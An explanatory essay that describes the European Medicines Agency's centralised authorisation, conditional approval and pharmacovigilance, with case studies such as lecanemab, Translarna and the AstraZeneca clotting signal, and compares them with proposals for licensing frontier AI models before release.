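# The European Medicines Agency's centralised authorisation as a model for licensing AI

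## How a medicine is authorised for the whole European Union

Under the centralised procedure, a company submits one application for a medicine, which leads to one scientific review and one decision for all 27 member states of the European Union. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the review, and the European Commission then takes the decision. If the Commission approves the medicine, the company receives a marketing authorisation, the legal permission to sell it in every member state. A refusal also applies across the Union, so the company may not sell the medicine in any member state.

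Some people want governments to require a similar licence for AI, which a developer would have to obtain before releasing a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time). Most of them have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind, not the EMA. European drug regulators have had sixty years to work on the questions that a licence raises: who may refuse it, on what evidence, and how long they may take to decide.

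Medicines fall under approval regulation, which means nobody may sell a product until a public authority has judged the developer's test evidence and approved it. Most products in Europe go through a lighter process called conformity assessment. A toy maker, for example, checks that a new toy meets set safety requirements, puts the CE mark on it and sells it, and no authority decides on that particular toy. For riskier products an outside body may do the checking, but still against requirements that somebody else set beforehand. The EU's AI Act relies on conformity assessment for the systems it classes as high-risk. An approval authority has more room for judgement, because it has to decide whether the evidence justifies selling the product at all.

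### From thalidomide to a single authorisation

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and by the time Grünenthal withdrew it in late 1961, the drug had caused severe malformations in thousands of children. West Germany had not required any authority to assess evidence of the drug's safety before it went on sale. In 1965 the six countries of the European Economic Community adopted Directive 65/65/EEC, which barred companies from marketing a medicine in a member state without authorisation from that state's authorities.

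Each country still made its own decisions. A company that wanted to sell across the Community had to apply in each country, and two agencies could reach different decisions on much the same file. Regulation 2309/93 created the agency and the centralised procedure, which began operating in 1995. Regulation 726/2004 replaced that earlier regulation and still applies.

Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 will replace the 2004 regulation. Parliament gave it final approval on 25 November 2026, and the text appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines, the new regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026 and most of its provisions apply from December 2028. A company that applies in 2027 will therefore still go through the 2004 procedure.

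National agencies authorise many medicines, including many generics, without EMA's centralised procedure. That procedure is compulsory for products of biotechnology, advanced therapies such as gene and cell treatments, orphan medicines (those for rare diseases), and new active substances for HIV and other viral diseases, cancer, diabetes, neurodegenerative disease, and autoimmune and other immune disorders. A company may choose it for other new substances, for a significant innovation, or where a single authorisation would serve patients across the Union. The recitals in the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the agreed February text of the new regulation, extend the compulsory list to priority antimicrobials and to any medicine with a new active substance.

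### The review in order

A company usually starts talking to EMA years before it applies for authorisation. It can ask for scientific advice on the design of its trials, such as which patients to enrol or what to measure. The advice is not binding on either side, but EMA will probably question a company later if it ignores the advice.

The company then assembles the dossier, which covers manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal work, and clinical trials in people. It runs and pays for the studies itself. The assessors do not repeat the trials, but they can send inspectors to a factory or a trial site, and the committee can ask an official laboratory to test the product. The new regulation expands these powers slightly. For many applications, the company will have to submit raw data electronically, and the committee may take account of evidence EMA received from other sources.

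EMA first validates the application by checking that nothing required is missing. The new regulation allows 20 days for this and lets EMA reject an application that is too deficient to evaluate. The timed scientific assessment begins once the application is valid.

EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* gives the time limit for the assessment as 210 "active" days, which exclude the time the company spends answering questions. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) is responsible for the assessment and gives the scientific opinion on an application. One CHMP member, the rapporteur, leads the assessment with a team from a national agency, and another, the co-rapporteur, does the same with a separate team. The two teams write their reports independently. Other CHMP members act as peer reviewers and check whether the reasoning in both reports is sound.

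Meanwhile, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which mainly assesses the safety of medicines already in use, appoints two rapporteurs of its own. They examine the company's risk management plan, which sets out how the company proposes to limit known risks after approval and learn more about uncertain ones.

By day 120 the CHMP merges all this into a report with a list of questions for the company. The clock stops, usually for three months, while the company writes its answers. The rapporteurs assess the answers, PRAC comments again, and by day 180 the CHMP adopts an updated report. Most of the time this report includes a list of outstanding issues, and the clock stops again, usually for a month. If major objections remain, the company may have to defend its case to the committee in person. The CHMP can also consult outside specialists and patients, typically about how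 doctors would use the medicine in practice.

The CHMP adopts its opinion by day 210. A favourable opinion includes the exact wording of the information for doctors and patients and any studies the company must carry out after approval. The Commission then has 67 days to decide. EMA publishes its assessment report with the commercially confidential parts removed, and it also makes refusals public.

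How long does this take in practice? With the usual clock-stops, and counting a month as 30 days, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Stage | Days on the legal clock | Calendar days since validation |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment, ending in the list of questions | 120 | 120 |
| First clock-stop | 0 | 210 |
| Assessment of the answers, ending in the outstanding issues | 60 | 270 |
| Second clock-stop | 0 | 300 |
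| Final assessment and CHMP opinion | 30 | 330 |
| Commission decision | up to 67 | up to 397 |

Without unusual delays, a medicine is authorised about 13 months after validation, including four months for the company to answer questions. EMA says the assessment takes around a year. For medicines of major public-health interest, the CHMP can agree to an accelerated assessment, which shortens the 210 days to 150. These periods begin once the dossier is finished, usually after years of trials.

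### Who votes and who decides

Each member state nominates one member of the CHMP and an alternate. The committee can co-opt up to five more members to add expertise it lacks. Iceland and Norway also send non-voting members. The members mostly come from national medicines agencies, which also supply the assessment teams, so EMA works more as a hub through which 27 agencies pool their staff than as a large central laboratory.

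The committee reaches most of its opinions by consensus. When it cannot agree, the majority view becomes its opinion, and EMA publishes the dissenting arguments with the names of the members who hold them. This is unusually open for a technical committee, and it lets companies, doctors and journalists see when a medicine was recommended only narrowly.

EMA gives the opinion, but the Commission has the power to grant a central authorisation. Under the regulation, EMA's chief task is to supply scientific opinions so that the EU institutions and member states can exercise their own powers. This is partly for a constitutional reason, as the EU's Court of Justice has limited how far the institutions may delegate discretionary powers to other bodies since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958. The arrangement also makes interference easier to spot. The Commission drafts a decision and puts it to a Standing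 Committee of member-state representatives, and it must explain in detail any differences between the draft and EMA's opinion. If a member state raises an important scientific question that the opinion did not address, the Commission may send the file back to EMA. Member states still decide prices and reimbursement, so an authorised medicine can be hard to get in a country whose health system declines to pay for it.

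The law puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The Commission must refuse authorisation if the benefit-risk balance is unfavourable, meaning that the medicine's demonstrated benefits do not outweigh its risks for the stated use. It must also refuse if the applicant "has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated" quality, safety or efficacy, so EMA does not have to prove that a medicine is dangerous. Authorisation does not change the company's civil or criminal liability under national law.

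Refusals are a poor measure of how strict the committee is, because a company that expects a negative opinion can withdraw its application first, and many applications that would have failed end that way. The new regulation allows withdrawal only until the CHMP has given its opinion, and the company must tell EMA its reasons, which EMA publishes. Approvals are easier to see. At one meeting in September 2026, the committee recommended 12 new medicines and new uses for another 11, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP)* (2026).

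Most of EMA's funding comes from fees paid by companies, according to the regulation's recitals, which add that the agency is nonetheless a public authority whose integrity needs safeguarding. An agency that depends on applicants for its income may be reluctant to disappoint them. Applicants pay for the examination whatever its outcome, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because an agency known for being harsh might still attract fewer optional applications.

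Finding independent experts is harder. Rare diseases and very new technologies have few specialists, and many of them work on the trials in question. As a compromise, the new regulation lets these specialists give their observations before the assessment is final but keeps them out of the committee's discussions and decisions. Regulators of any young technology would face the same shortage of independent experts.

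### A contested case: lecanemab

Lecanemab, sold by the company Eisai as Leqembi, is an antibody against amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Eisai applied to market it for early Alzheimer's based on a main study in which 1,795 people received either lecanemab or a placebo. The main measure was a dementia rating scale from 0 to 18, with higher scores for greater impairment. After 18 months, the average score had risen by 1.21 points in the lecanemab group and 1.66 in the placebo group. Both groups had worsened on average, but the lecanemab group had worsened by 0.45 points less.

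But the medicine also had a side effect called ARIA (amyloid-related imaging abnormalities), which involves swelling and potential bleeding in the brain. Most cases caused no symptoms, but some patients were hospitalised with large bleeds. The risk was highest in people with two copies of ApoE4, a gene variant that also raises the risk of Alzheimer's. On 25 July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusing authorisation because it judged the benefit too small to outweigh the risks (EMA, 2024).

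A company that receives a negative opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. The CHMP then appoints a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur, who look only at the points the company raises. They may use only the scientific data that were available at the time of the first opinion. Eisai could not run another trial, then, but it could analyse the old one again and ask for less. It proposed to restrict the medicine to people with one copy of ApoE4 or none, and it left the 274 participants with two copies out of the analysis. The results for the remaining 1,521 appear in a second notice from EMA (2024):

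| | All patients | One or no copy of ApoE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in dementia score, lecanemab | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Rise in dementia score, placebo | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| Swelling (ARIA-E), lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small bleeds (ARIA-H), lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |

On 14 November 2024 the CHMP reversed itself and recommended authorisation for the narrower group, with demanding conditions. Patients need an MRI scan before treatment starts and again before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses. A controlled access programme is meant to restrict the drug to the narrower group, and Eisai must run a further safety study and an EU-wide registry of patients.

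The benefit that the committee found too small in July had grown only from 0.45 points to 0.53, so the reversal rested mainly on the lower risk. That risk was still well above the risk with placebo. Among people in the restricted group who took placebo, 1.3% had swelling and 6.8% had small bleeds. The CHMP itself had singled out the people with two copies in July, so Eisai had not picked the subgroup by searching the data for a flattering result. The CHMP was probably answering a different question in November, because it judges a medicine for a stated use in stated patients, and Eisai had changed the patients.

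Before granting the authorisation, the Commission asked the CHMP whether safety information that had emerged since November called for a different opinion, and whether the safety measures were worded clearly enough to work in practice. By 27 February 2025 the committee had concluded that its opinion could stand. The procedure's time limits are real, but they can be exceeded when someone has a serious question. The Commission granted the authorisation in April 2025, five months after the opinion and well past the usual 67 days.

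### What the new regulation changes

From December 2028 the CHMP will have 180 days to reach its opinion instead of 210. The limit for accelerated assessment will stay at 150 days. If companies still take four months to answer questions, the time from validation to opinion will fall from about 330 days to about 300, a reduction of a tenth or less. Another provision may do more to shorten the queue. It will let the CHMP stop a review within the first 90 days if the data turn out to be too poor or immature to assess, after giving the company a chance to correct the file.

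The agreed text of February 2026 also shortens the Commission's part. Under the 2004 regulation, the Commission has 15 days to draft a decision and another 15 to adopt it once the Standing Committee has given its view. The new text cuts each period to 12 days. The Standing Committee deliberates between the two, so the new article gives no single total to compare with the 67 days. A company that wants a re-examination will have 12 days to request it instead of 15.

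The reform changes EMA's committees more than its deadlines. According to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), by the Commission's health department, DG SANTE, EMA now has six committees for human medicines: the CHMP, PRAC, and one each for orphan medicines, children's medicines, advanced therapies and herbal products. Only the CHMP and PRAC will remain. The CHMP will gain representatives of patients and of health professionals, whom the Commission will select through a public call. Working parties will provide the CHMP with specialist knowledge, for example of rare diseases. Whether that will be enough is open to dispute. EPTRI welcomed much of the reform but still considers keeping dedicated, permanent paediatric expertise within EMA one of the unsolved problems.

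A few provisions will apply before 2028. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) lists those that apply from 23 December 2026, including new tools against medicine shortages, an incentive for developing antibiotics, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop unusual products under supervision and adapted rules.

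## Early approval on incomplete data, and monitoring after approval

A trial can show that a medicine works and still miss some of its harms, because it includes too few people for rare ones to turn up. Suppose that a harm strikes each user independently with probability p. The chance that all n people in a trial escape it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that still fits a trial without a single case, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

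(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 people take a medicine and none of them develops liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. That rate would mean 1,000 cases among a million later users.

The rule of three assumes that later users resemble the people in the trial, but they often differ. Trials tend to leave out pregnant women, very frail people and people who take several other drugs, and doctors may later prescribe the medicine to all of them. The rule also doesn't cover harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts. In the main lecanemab study, about 900 people received the drug for 18 months, so a harm that none of them suffered could still affect 1 user in 300. Ruling out a harm at 1 in 100,000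 would take 300,000 participants without a case. No regulator asks for a trial that large, so regulators approve medicines with some of the risk unknown and keep monitoring them in use.

### Conditional marketing authorisation

For some medicines the EU accepts even less evidence at the start. The applicant has to explain any missing data, and EMA's *Pre-authorisation guidance* says that writing "Not Applicable" beside an absent study is not enough. One accepted reason is that the company is requesting a conditional marketing authorisation, which lasts one year, can be renewed, and obliges the company to supply the remaining data. Skovlund, a Norwegian statistician who works with the CHMP, says in a talk that this route is open to medicines for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, medicines for use in emergencies, and orphan medicines.

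EUPATI's *Non-standard marketing authorisations*, a training text for patients, lists four conditions, and a medicine must meet all of them:

- The benefit-risk balance is positive on the data available so far.
- The company is likely to provide comprehensive clinical data later.
- The medicine meets an unmet medical need. Either no satisfactory authorised treatment exists, or the new medicine offers patients a major advantage over it.
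- The benefit to public health of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of not yet having the rest of the data.

The committee must still find that benefits outweigh risks, but it can do so with less certainty. The second condition, that the applicant is likely to supply the missing data later, is difficult to judge because it is a forecast. Once patients can get a medicine on prescription, they have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so early approval can make those data harder to collect.

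The company must apply for renewal at least six months before the authorisation expires and send an interim report on its obligations, according to *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a summary by PPRI, a network of pricing and reimbursement authorities. For a one-year authorisation, the first renewal application is therefore due after only six months on the market. The CHMP then has 90 days to decide whether the medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks and whether to change the obligations or their deadlines. EMA publishes the list of obligations. Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, notes that the information for doctors and patients must include a statement that the approval is conditional.

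At each yearly review, the CHMP can recommend renewal, non-renewal or a standard authorisation, as BioPharm International's *Conditional marketing authorization has positive impact* explains. To get a standard authorisation, the company must fulfil its obligations and confirm that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the text of the new regulation that the Council of the EU circulated in February, a medicine that already has a standard authorisation will also be able to get conditional approval for a new use.

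People often confuse conditional authorisation with three other arrangements:

| Route | What is unusual about it | What the company ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional authorisation | Data are incomplete, but the company can still produce them | A one-year approval that can become a standard one |
| Authorisation under exceptional circumstances | The company cannot reasonably be expected ever to produce full data | An approval with yearly reassessment, which normally stays exceptional |
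| Accelerated assessment | The CHMP works to a shorter deadline | Whatever type of approval the data support |
| Rolling review | The CHMP assesses data in batches before the formal application | Whatever type of approval the data support |

The smallpox drug tecovirimat, for example, was authorised under exceptional circumstances because there are no smallpox patients to test it on. During the COVID-19 pandemic, EMA combined rolling review with conditional authorisation. The CHMP began reading data on AstraZeneca's vaccine on 1 October 2020, the company applied on 12 January 2021, and the Commission authorised the vaccine on 29 January. The new regulation adds a temporary emergency authorisation for future public-health emergencies.

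### What became of the conditional approvals

EMA's 2017 report *Conditional marketing authorisation* reviews the first ten years of conditional authorisation, covering 30 medicines approved up to June 2016. Eleven had moved to a standard authorisation, after four years on average. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. EMA had not had to suspend or revoke any of the authorisations.

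That record looks better than it should because a medicine whose confirming trial succeeds on time leaves the conditional group quickly, while one with disappointing results can stay in it for years. Translarna, whose authorisation the Commission eventually declined to renew, was one of the 17. The review also came too early to include the approvals of late 2016, two of which were later revoked.

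Use of the route has grown since then. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, later counted more than 55 conditional authorisations since 2006. It quoted Filip Josephson, a CHMP member from the Swedish agency, as saying that most were for cancer patients who had no satisfactory options left.

One of the revocations went much as the law intends. Lartruvo (olaratumab), a treatment for soft-tissue sarcoma, received conditional approval in November 2016 based on a trial of 133 patients, in which those who took it with standard chemotherapy lived almost a year longer than those on chemotherapy alone. Results from the confirmatory trial of 509 patients, released in January 2019, showed a median survival of about 20 months in both groups. EMA recommended withdrawal in April, and the Commission revoked the authorisation in July.

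Translarna (ataluren) took far longer. PTC Therapeutics developed it for patients with one type of mutation that causes Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The first main trial had 174 participants and measured how far they could walk in six minutes. After 48 weeks, patients on the lower of two doses had lost about 30 metres less than patients on placebo, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The CHMP recommended refusal in January 2014 but changed its mind in May after a re-examination. The Commission granted a conditional authorisation that July, which required PTC to complete a second trial.

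The second trial, in 230 boys, found a difference of about 15 metres, which was not statistically significant. The CHMP renewed the authorisation anyway and asked for a third trial. That trial, reported in 2022, also missed its main goal, because the drug made no significant difference in the group of patients PTC had chosen in advance for the main analysis. PTC pointed to a significant difference of about 14 metres across all participants, and to a registry in which treated boys seemed to keep walking longer than untreated boys in an older study.

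In September 2023 the CHMP recommended against renewal, and it confirmed this in January 2024. The Commission then sent the opinion back and asked the committee to weigh all the evidence again, including the registry. The committee reached the same conclusion in June and, after another re-examination, again in October. On 28 March 2025 the Commission declined to renew the authorisation, ten years and eight months after granting it.

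Each renewal is easy to defend on its own. The drug seemed fairly safe, patients had few alternatives, and a further trial was on its way, so the company was still "likely" to provide the data. But that reasoning applies equally after a failed trial, provided the company agrees to start another, and the four conditions don't limit how many times it may do so. Families who believed the drug was helping also had strong reasons to oppose its removal, and the Commission left member states some room to let existing patients continue.

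The Commission gave Ocaliva (obeticholic acid) conditional approval in December 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts of the liver. The approval rested largely on a blood marker, and a later trial was supposed to show whether patients did better. In that trial of 334 patients, the disease worsened or the patient died about as often on Ocaliva as on placebo. The CHMP recommended revoking the approval in June 2024. The drug's defenders replied that the trial had become unreliable, partly because patients in the placebo group could leave and get an approved treatment. They also said that data from ordinary practice looked better.

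The Commission revoked Ocaliva's authorisation at the end of August. The holder, Advanz Pharma, went to the EU's General Court, and on 5 September the court's president suspended the revocation while considering the company's request for interim relief. The suspension ended in November, and the revocation took effect. The interim ruling settled only whether Ocaliva could stay on sale during the lawsuit, but it kept the drug on the market for weeks after the regulator had found that its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. Revoking an authorisation meets more resistance than refusing a first application because it takes away existing sales and an existing treatment.

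### How regulators look for harm after approval

Pharmacovigilance, the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines in use, starts before the first sale, when PRAC examines the risk management plan during the review. The plan covers known risks, suspected risks and missing information, such as the effects in pregnancy. It might include a patient registry, a further study or a warning card for patients to carry.

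After approval, doctors, pharmacists and patients can report suspected side effects to the national agency or the company without having to show that the medicine caused them. A company must pass on a report of a serious suspected reaction within 15 days, and a report of a non-serious one in the EU within 90 days. The reports go into EudraVigilance, a database that EMA runs for the whole EU. Companies also submit periodic reports reassessing the medicine's benefits and risks, usually every six months for the first two years on the market and less often after that.

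EMA and the national agencies search the database for signals. A signal is information that suggests a new link between a medicine and a harm, or a new aspect of a known link, and that justifies a closer look. One statistical tool for finding signals is the reporting odds ratio, which compares how often a harm appears among the reports for one drug with how often it appears among the reports for all the others. Here is an invented example:

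| | Reports of the harm | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 |

The ratio is (a/b)/(c/d), which is (20/980)/(1,000/199,000), or about 4.1. The odds that a report concerns this harm are about four times as high for the drug as for the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.4. EMA's screening normally flags a drug-harm pair when the lower end of the interval is above 1 and the database holds at least three or five cases, depending on the medicine.

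This doesn't mean that the drug makes the harm four times as likely. The database holds only reports, so nobody can tell from it how many people took the drug without trouble, or had trouble and never reported it. If a newspaper story prompts 20 more patients to report the same harm, the ratio rises to about 8.1, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. The harm may also come from the illness being treated rather than the drug. The ratio can also understate a risk. If a drug attracts many reports of sore arms, a rare and serious harm makes up a smaller share of its reports and becomes harder to spot.

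People therefore have to read the cases. Once EMA or a national agency has validated a signal, a PRAC rapporteur has 30 days to confirm it. PRAC then looks at whether the timing fits, whether a biological mechanism is plausible, and what trials and other studies show. It may ask the company for more data. If it finds a real risk, the mildest measure it can recommend is a new warning in the product information, perhaps with a letter to doctors. It can also recommend a further study, a restriction to certain patients, suspension of the authorisation until the company resolves the problem, or revocation.

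When PRAC recommends a more serious measure on a centrally authorised medicine, its recommendation usually goes to the CHMP for an opinion and then to the Commission for a decision. That takes time, so the law also provides for urgent restrictions. According to the Council of the EU text, the new regulation lets a company or an authority impose these on its own initiative when public health is at risk. Authorities will also be able to evaluate evidence beyond what the company provides and recommend that the company change the terms of its authorisation.

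### The clotting signal of 2021

When the Commission authorised AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in January 2021, about 12,000 people had received it in the trials EMA assessed. By the rule of three, a harm that none of them had suffered could still affect 1 person in 4,000, and the harm that later emerged was much rarer.

In early March, Austria stopped using one batch after a vaccinated person died with multiple blood clots. Denmark paused the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France and Italy followed on 15 March. Clots overall were no more common after vaccination than expected in the general population, but some cases stood out for a rare combination of clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot.

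To test whether this was chance, PRAC compared the reported cases with the number expected without a vaccine. By 16 March, it would have expected 1.35 cases of clots in the brain's veins among people under 50 within 14 days of vaccination, but there had been 12. This comparison is stronger evidence than a reporting odds ratio, because health services knew roughly how many people they had vaccinated. On 18 March PRAC concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks but that a link with these rare clots was possible, and it recommended a warning.

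More reports came in over the next few weeks:

| Data up to | People vaccinated in the UK and European Economic Area | Clots in the brain's veins | Clots in abdominal veins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2021 | about 25 million | 62 | 24 |
| 4 April 2021 | about 34 million | 169 | 53 |

PRAC reviewed in depth the 86 cases from the March data, 18 of which were fatal. On 7 April it concluded that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect. A plausible mechanism was an immune reaction like one sometimes caused by the blood thinner heparin. Later that month EMA put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people. At that rate, about 0.1 cases would be expected among the 12,000 people in the trials.

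In under two weeks, reports of clots in the brain's veins rose from 2.5 to 5 per million people vaccinated, though the vaccine had not changed. The early figure was too low because some patients fell ill a week or two after the injection, and because doctors began looking for the condition and reporting it once they had heard the news. A regulator that acts quickly on a safety signal has to rely on incomplete figures like this one.

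National governments drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Germany largely limited the vaccine to people aged 60 and over, and Denmark dropped it from its programme. EMA had judged only whether the vaccine should remain available in the Union, so neither decision contradicted it. The balance of benefit and risk could easily be different for a young person in a country with few infections and other vaccines to offer.

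The vaccine kept its conditional authorisation and received a standard one in October 2022. AstraZeneca gave up that authorisation in 2024, for commercial reasons.

### Phased review and regulatory sandboxes

The new regulation makes phased review permanent, extending the approach of the pandemic's rolling reviews to other promising medicines. The Commission's 2023 proposal reserved it for medicines likely to bring an exceptional advance against serious diseases. EMA has already begun to work this way. Walder Wyss' *EMA* (2026), a law firm's note from July, describes the phased review of daraxonrasib, a drug for pancreatic cancer that has spread. The CHMP assesses the quality, laboratory and clinical data as they become available, so part of the work is finished when the company submits its full application. The standards for approval stay the same. However, assessors may spend months on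 a medicine whose last trial then fails, which is a good reason to limit phased review to a few candidates.

Regulatory sandboxes are for products that do not fit the rules at all. Cordò's *Regulatory Sandbox*, a set of EMA slides from 2026, gives two tests. First, scientific or regulatory obstacles must make it impossible to develop and authorise the product in full compliance with existing requirements, so that targeted technical changes to those requirements are essential. Second, the product's unusual features must be likely to contribute distinctively to its quality, safety or efficacy, or to make a major contribution to patients' access to care.

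For each sandbox, EMA draws up a plan that names the requirements to adapt, justifies each change, and sets a timeframe and a programme for generating evidence. After consulting the national agencies, EMA makes a recommendation, but only the Commission can establish the sandbox. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, reports that each sandbox will have an end date and that regulators will review it at least once a year against agreed milestones. EMA's chief medical officer, Steffen Thirstrup, said in October that the first sandboxes could come before the end of 2026.

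A sandbox does not replace marketing authorisation, and Cordò rejects the idea that it lowers standards. Whether it does will depend on how strictly the Commission reads the word "indispensable", since any company with an unusual product can argue that the ordinary rules were not written for it. The original proposal had some protection against this. According to Covington's *EU Pharma Legislation Review Series* (2023), the authorisation could depart from the usual requirements only as far as strictly necessary, and the leaflet had to tell patients that the medicine was developed in a sandbox. National regulators could suspend or restrict its use.

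## Proposals to license AI before release

Most people who want governments to license AI cite the FDA, which approves drugs and medical devices in the United States. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reprints both men's arguments and several others.

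The EMA is barely mentioned in the debate over licensing AI before release. The more detailed proposals borrow from the FDA's review of medical devices, the certification of American aircraft, or EU agencies for energy and data protection, and none uses the EMA's centralised procedure as a model.

### What the licensing proposals would require

The proposal from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, stays closest to the FDA's approach. *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. It recommends requiring approval for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. The developer would carry the burden of proof and have to include third-party audits in its evidence. Developers would also have to notify regulators of large training runs, well before the approval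 stage. In high-risk fields, a company that built on an approved model would need separate approval for its own application. After release, developers would have to disclose incidents, including near misses, and restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful.

The proposal is modelled on the FDA's regime for Class III medical devices, the riskiest kind, and not on its regime for drugs. In Europe, EMA does not authorise medical devices. Instead, a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state, checks a high-risk device against set requirements, and the maker then puts the CE mark on it. A literal translation of the proposal into European law would therefore use this process, called conformity assessment, rather than authorisation by EMA.

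The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, also studied the FDA but reached a different view of where approval should be required. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI regulator, and it calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. In its view, FDA-style review best suits applications, because an assessor can check whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use. For base models, it would draw on how financial regulation treats systemic risk, and would require at least clear documentation, including of the training data.

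AI Now also wants developers to prove that their products work. Debates about AI policy concentrate on harm, whereas the CHMP always has evidence of both benefits and harms and can judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. An authority that assessed only the safety of an AI model could not make that comparison, and would have to decide what level of risk was acceptable regardless of the benefits.

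Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) draws mainly on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Its process would start before the model exists:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more computation than a set threshold applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how capabilities will progress, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
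2. While the regulator monitors the training, it lists the requirements that this particular model must meet before release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the regulator checks the results of the experiments against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

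Unlike EMA's scientific advice, Salvador's list of requirements would bind both sides. The first difficulty Salvador raises is that a developer could deploy a model without permission, for example inside its own company. A training permit reduces this problem because the regulator at least knows that the model exists.

*Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, proposes licensing systems according to their use rather than their size. A firm would have to demonstrate that its AI is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before deploying it in a high-risk field. The appropriateness requirement goes beyond product safety, because an authority could reject a system that works exactly as its maker intended.

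| Proposal | Who would need permission | When | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Developers of foundation models, and makers of some high-risk applications | Before sale | Safety, with third-party audits |
| AI Now Institute (lessons, no scheme endorsed) | Mainly makers of applications | Before sale | Safety and efficacy for a given use |
| *Certified Safe* | Developers above a computation threshold | Before training and again before release | Compliance with each requirement, by experiment |
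| Malgieri and Pasquale | Firms deploying AI in high-risk fields | Before deployment | Security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability |

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for proof of safety before release. In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation for the leading developers. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

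A power to block is weaker than a licence, because the developer may go ahead if the authority does nothing. The United States has used both systems for drugs. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938 after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts that the Act let a company sell a drug unless the FDA rejected it as unsafe within 60 days. Since 1962 companies have needed the FDA's approval first. Amodei's outline resembles the 1938 rule, but it would apply to training rather than sale. When an agency is overworked, products go through by default under such a rule but are delayed under a licence.

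### Proposals for a European AI agency

The European Parliament asked the Commission in 2017 to create an EU agency for robotics and AI. The Commission thought this unnecessary and appointed an expert group to advise it instead. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues revived the idea in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They drafted terms of reference for the agency and revised them after a stakeholder meeting, a focus group and interviews with ten experts.

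The agency proposed by Stahl and colleagues would be independent and have 13 functions. These would include recommending changes to legislation, identifying uses of AI that the EU should restrict, running an alert system for AI risks, and developing criteria for conformity assessment. None of the 13 would let it approve or refuse a product. Stahl and colleagues wanted a body with "mainly soft law powers", and they describe its role as advisory. Like EMA, it would have rapporteurs to coordinate its opinions and a network of national authorities, but it would not give opinions on applications for authorisation.

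Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, argues that the EU still needs a stronger agency even though the Commission now has an AI Office. He says an agency would bring more coherent policy, better risk assessment, international cooperation and technological sovereignty. It could provide all of these benefits without approving products.

The most forceful of the European proposals, *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026), would turn an existing executive agency of the Commission into a Digital Enforcement Agency. The agency could investigate and audit the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose AI models, and enforce EU law against them. Companies would not need anyone's permission to start selling.

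### The AI Act's route to market

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as a module of the New Legislative Framework, the product-safety law behind the CE mark. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, check it against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does the checking itself. Outside organisations called notified bodies check some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside check.

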